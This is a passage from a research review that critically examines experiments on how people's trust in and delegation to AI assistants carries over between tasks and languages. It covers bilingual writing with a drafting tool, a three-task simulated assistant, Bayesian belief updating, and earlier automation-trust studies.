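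The farming experiment also shows no sign that errors on easy tasks reduced reliance more than errors on hard ones. A systematic error reduced delegation by 18 to 32 percentage points on the easy crop and by about 40 on the hard one, although delegation of the hard crop also started higher.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance depends on how clearly users understand what a tool can do. Errors on simple diagrams may surprise people, but the pattern is easy to notice, and people can learn to work around it. They expect errors without a noticeable pattern to reduce reliance more. On the easy crop in the farming experiment, the intermittent error was random and the constant one was predictable, yet people relied less on the AI with the constant error. This is weak evidence against their expectation because the noise also changed. Perhaps, too, predictability encourages reliance only when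 the tool is predictably good at something, and the constant error made the AI predictably worse than most people at the easy crop.

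## Two later experiments: bilingual writing and a three-task assistant

Erlei and Gadiraju later ran two experiments with Shreyan Biswas, using tasks that people really give to language models instead of the invented crops of the farming experiment. In the first, bilingual writers used an AI drafting tool less in English if they had started in Spanish, but this result rests on very few writers. In the second, people's beliefs about an assistant's accuracy on one task partly carried over to the next. This result is better supported, but some carry-over was reasonable in that experiment, and its size is uncertain.

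### Writing in two languages

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs*, recruited 32 bilingual people in writing-related jobs, which could include teaching and translation. Each wrote one advertisement in English and one in Spanish for the wildlife charity WWF. Half started in English and half in Spanish, and each group had eight native speakers of each language. Writers whose advertisements ranked in the top fifth for persuasiveness earned a bonus of £4 to £10.

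The writing assistant ran on the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Writers could ask it to draft text from a prompt, rewrite a passage in one of six persuasive styles, or continue a sentence by a few words. The researchers expected it to be worse in Spanish, and on their benchmarks it mostly was. It scored 75% in English and 43% in Spanish on the first turn of an instruction-following test, though it handled paraphrases about equally well in both languages.

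In English, writers used the drafting tool 28 times when English came first and 10 times when Spanish came first (p = 0.04). In Spanish, they used it more when they had already written in English than when Spanish came first (p = 0.017). Biswas and colleagues conclude that writers generalised from one language to the other. They infer that weaker Spanish drafts discouraged people from using the tool in English, and see moderate evidence that good English drafts encouraged them to use it in Spanish.

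The same group, the 16 people who started in English, used the tool more in both languages. If that group happened to include a few more people who like drafting with AI, this would happen even if experience in one language had no effect on what people did in the other. The Spanish result therefore adds little support to the English one.

Two or three heavy users could account for much of the gap, because 28 uses among 16 people is fewer than two each. The significance test allows for chance differences between groups, but a t-test is unreliable for small samples of counts like these. The rewriting styles, which writers used much less, showed no clear pattern. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because it would have reduced use in the second advertisement whatever its language. A far larger sample would have helped, as would a record of each writer's previous use of AI tools.

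The two tasks were also closely connected, because writers had already written one advertisement for the charity when they began the second. Some may have translated the first one themselves, and others may have asked the drafting tool to do it. Either would change how much they used the tool, even if their opinion of it stayed the same.

The researchers also measured reliance by comparing the AI's passages with the finished advertisements. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, calculated how similar the lists were, and gave longer passages more weight. In English, similarity was 14.7% higher when English came first. In Spanish, the order made a difference of only 1%, which doesn't match the large difference in how often people used the drafting tool. Biswas and colleagues report no significance test for either figure. The measure is an average over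 the AI's passages, so it shows how closely they resembled the final text but gives little indication of how much of that text the AI wrote. Someone who kept one short passage and wrote everything else could still score highly.

To test whether any of this affected the quality of the advertisements, the researchers gave 720 other people £1.50 each to divide between themselves and WWF. Each person first read either one advertisement or the charity's own mission statement. They gave about 72p on average, and the order in which the writers had used the two languages made no difference. Advertisements that the model wrote alone did not bring in significantly more or less either. The one exception was that 31% of people who read English advertisements written without AI gave nothing, compared with 16% of those who read the mission statement (p = 0.026), but this is one comparison among many.

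Using the AI had no clear effect on donations, so it is hard to say that writers who used it less relied on it too little. The experiment may have been a poor test of this. Biswas and colleagues point out that people's willingness to give is difficult to change, and that short advertisements leave little room for skill or AI help to show.

### Beliefs about a three-task assistant

In their 2026 experiment, Biswas and colleagues had 240 American adults work with one simulated assistant on three tasks in random order: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about images. Each task had ten rounds. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images.

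In every round, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in themselves. They also gave both ratings before each task began.

People whose belief in the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief about 3 points higher, on average. Once the researchers adjusted for this, starting beliefs were nearly the same for all three tasks, so people seem to have had little idea in advance of which ones the assistant would do well.

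Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because they regard the tasks as unrelated. That standard is too strict because their participants, unlike those in the farming experiment, gave their starting belief before seeing the assistant attempt the new task, and its record on the previous task was the best evidence they had about the assistant.

How much they should have carried over depends on how closely an AI's accuracy on one task tracks its accuracy on another. If accuracy varies equally widely on both tasks, and beliefs respond in proportion to the evidence, the right share equals the correlation between the two accuracies. With a correlation of 0.3, for example, they should have carried over 3 points in 10. Nobody in the experiment could know the true correlation, but zero is a strange guess because stronger language models tend to beat weaker ones at most tasks.

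### Carry-over or general optimism

The beliefs may also not have carried over at all. Some people expect more of AI than others do, whatever the task. In this experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a starting belief about 8 points higher. An optimist will tend to think highly of the AI both at the end of one task and at the start of the next, and this alone would produce a correlation.

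The researchers estimated the relationship in several ways. The table shows how much the starting belief on a new task changes with each 10-point increase in the predictor, with standard errors in brackets.

| Predictor | Method | Change in starting belief |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after previous task | Simple regression | 4.3 (0.5) |
| Belief after previous task | Main model, with a separate baseline for each person | 3.0 (0.4) |
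| Belief after previous task | Each person compared only with themselves | 0.4 (0.5), not significant |
| AI's actual accuracy on previous task | Without belief in the model | 0.9 (0.2) |
| AI's actual accuracy on previous task | With belief in the model | 0.2 (0.2), not significant |

The main model gives each person their own baseline, but it assumes that these baselines are unrelated to what people believed after the previous task. Optimism violates this assumption because it affects both. The estimate did not change when the researchers also controlled for AI literacy and how much people enjoy thinking, but they did not include general trust in automation in this check.

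Comparing each person only with themselves removes stable optimism entirely, and the carry-over almost disappears. This estimate, which is in the paper's appendix and not discussed in the main text, is probably too low. Suppose someone happens to start the second task with an unusually high opinion of the AI. Because people change their minds slowly, they will probably finish that task with a high opinion too. Their starting belief on the third task will then tend to be lower than on the second, even though it follows a high final opinion. With only two comparisons per person, this lowers the estimate and can hide real carry-over.

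The AI's actual accuracy is better evidence because the random order of the tasks determined it. Optimists were as likely as anyone else to come from the task where the assistant did badly. Each 10 points of accuracy on the previous task still raised the starting belief on the next by 0.9 points, so people coming from the image questions would start about 5 points higher than people coming from grammar. Optimism can't explain this difference, which means some carry-over is real.

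The last row of the table is compatible with this result, though it seems to contradict it. Biswas and colleagues use that row to argue that expectations depend on people's impressions and not on the AI's true performance. They describe the model in that row as replacing belief with accuracy, but it includes both. Accuracy changes what people believe by the end of a task, and that belief affects what they expect at the start of the next one. Accuracy therefore explains little more once the model holds that belief constant.

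The size of the carry-over is harder to determine. If 10 points of accuracy moved people's final belief by 3 points, a rise of 0.9 points in the next starting belief would match the main estimate of 3 in 10, but if they moved it by 6 points, the carry-over would be half as large. The assistant was also always worst at grammar and best at images, so the tasks themselves, as well as its accuracy on them, may have shaped what people expected next.

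### How fast people learned

Within each task, the researchers compared people's changes of mind with Bayes' rule, the standard account of how far new evidence should move a belief. After the AI's answer number *t* on a task, the belief should move by:

(*f* − *m*) / (*n*₀ + *t*)

Here *f* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *m* is the belief just before that answer, as a proportion. The term *n*₀ measures the strength of the starting belief as a number of imaginary earlier answers. Someone who starts at 60% with an *n*₀ of 9 reasons as though they had already seen nine answers, 5.4 of them right.

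To estimate *n*₀, the researchers asked people before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. A person at 60% who says 64% and 54% has an *n*₀ of 9. If the first answer is then wrong, the belief should move by (0 − 0.60) / (9 + 1), or −6 points, to 54%. If the second answer is right, the belief should move by (1 − 0.54) / (9 + 2), or about +4 points, to 58%. The steps get smaller as evidence accumulates.

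People moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the Bayesian step. The estimate was 52% of that step with the strictest checks on the quality of people's answers, and 47% to 49% with looser checks. The person in the example would drop from 60% to about 57% after the first wrong answer. Since *n*₀ comes from people's own predictions, they changed their minds more slowly than they had said they would.

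Measurement error may explain part of this. Two slider answers give only a rough estimate of *n*₀, and random error in the calculated steps makes a regression underestimate how closely people followed them. The strictest checks also left only 3,430 updates from 7,200 rounds.

If people learn this slowly, carry-over lasts longer. Suppose a good experience on the previous task raises someone's starting belief by 3 points. With an *n*₀ of 9, a Bayesian's belief would still be 1.4 points too high after ten answers, while the belief of someone taking half-sized steps would be about 2 points too high.

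### From belief to delegation

People delegated more when they believed more in the AI and less when they were more confident in themselves. In the model that includes both, 10 more points of belief raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and 10 more points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. A 50% chance of delegating would rise to 55% in the first case and fall to 46% in the second. The two effects are similar in size given their standard errors, although Biswas and colleagues call belief the dominant driver.

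These figures suggest that carry-over had little effect on what people did. If a belief that is 10 points higher after one task is 3 points higher before the next, the chance of delegating rises by about 1.4 percentage points. The 5-point difference between people who had just done the image task and those who had just done the grammar task would change it by only about 2.5 points, less than half the fall in delegation on the easy crop in the farming experiment. The comparison is rough, because the researchers did not directly test whether the AI's performance on one task changed delegation on the next.

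They also conclude that people delegate based more on their beliefs than on the AI's actual accuracy, but this design cannot establish that. At the same stated belief, the odds of delegating were about three times as high for image questions as for grammar questions, and the AI was also three times as accurate on images as on grammar. People may have responded to its accuracy in ways that their ratings did not capture, or they may have felt surer of their own grammar.

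### Earlier evidence of spillover

Other researchers have found spillover in different settings. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, had 300 people judge an AI's labels for familiar and unfamiliar shapes or animals, without telling them whether the AI was right. When the AI had just identified a familiar item correctly, the odds that people accepted its label for the next unfamiliar one were about 1.6 times as high. This was sensible, since they had little else to go on. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, found that one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones, according to Biswas and colleagues. Work on automated equipment is much older. Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two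 gauges during a simulated drone flight, each with an automated aid of different reliability. In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), they found that people tended to treat a perfect aid and an unreliable one as a single unit.

Keller and Rice described much the same behaviour fifteen years before Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, who knew of no earlier test of choice independence. Their claim to be first holds in a narrow sense, because the gauge studies were about trust in separate aids and did not test an axiom of choice. But the general finding that one unreliable aid can damage trust in a reliable one was not new.

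### Proposals for keeping tasks apart

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju suggest several ways to limit spillover. An assistant could show its accuracy separately for each task, or present different tasks in visibly different ways. It could also warn users when its quality is likely to change, for example when they switch language. Neither of their experiments tested these measures, but other studies are relevant to the first two.

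Showing people the AI's accuracy on each task does not seem to be enough to prevent spillover. It occurred in the farming experiment even though people could look up the AI's errors on each crop. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, describe an earlier study by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw with a similar result. Feedback on each component helped people tell the components apart, but one unreliable component still lowered trust in the others.

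The evidence on separate presentation is mixed. Lopez and colleagues had 82 students control the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, using either one voice assistant for the whole house or a different one for each room. The automation worked perfectly at first, then became only 60% reliable in one room. Students' reported trust changed for all four rooms if they had a single assistant, but fell only for the faulty room if they had four. Both groups cut back their use of the automation only in the faulty room, so the separate voices affected reported trust but not use. Differences in appearance alone may have even less effect. Lopez and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kluck and others with four simulated drones, in which spillover occurred whether the drones looked alike or differed in colour, size and wing shape.

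None of these studies tested warnings about a change in quality. The closest evidence comes from Pareek and colleagues, who made their AI much less accurate for a while and then restored its accuracy. Just before it recovered, some people read that its underlying model had been updated. Their trust ended up higher than it had been before the errors, while people who saw the same improvement without the message did not fully regain their trust. It is still unknown whether a warning about one task would also change trust in the others.
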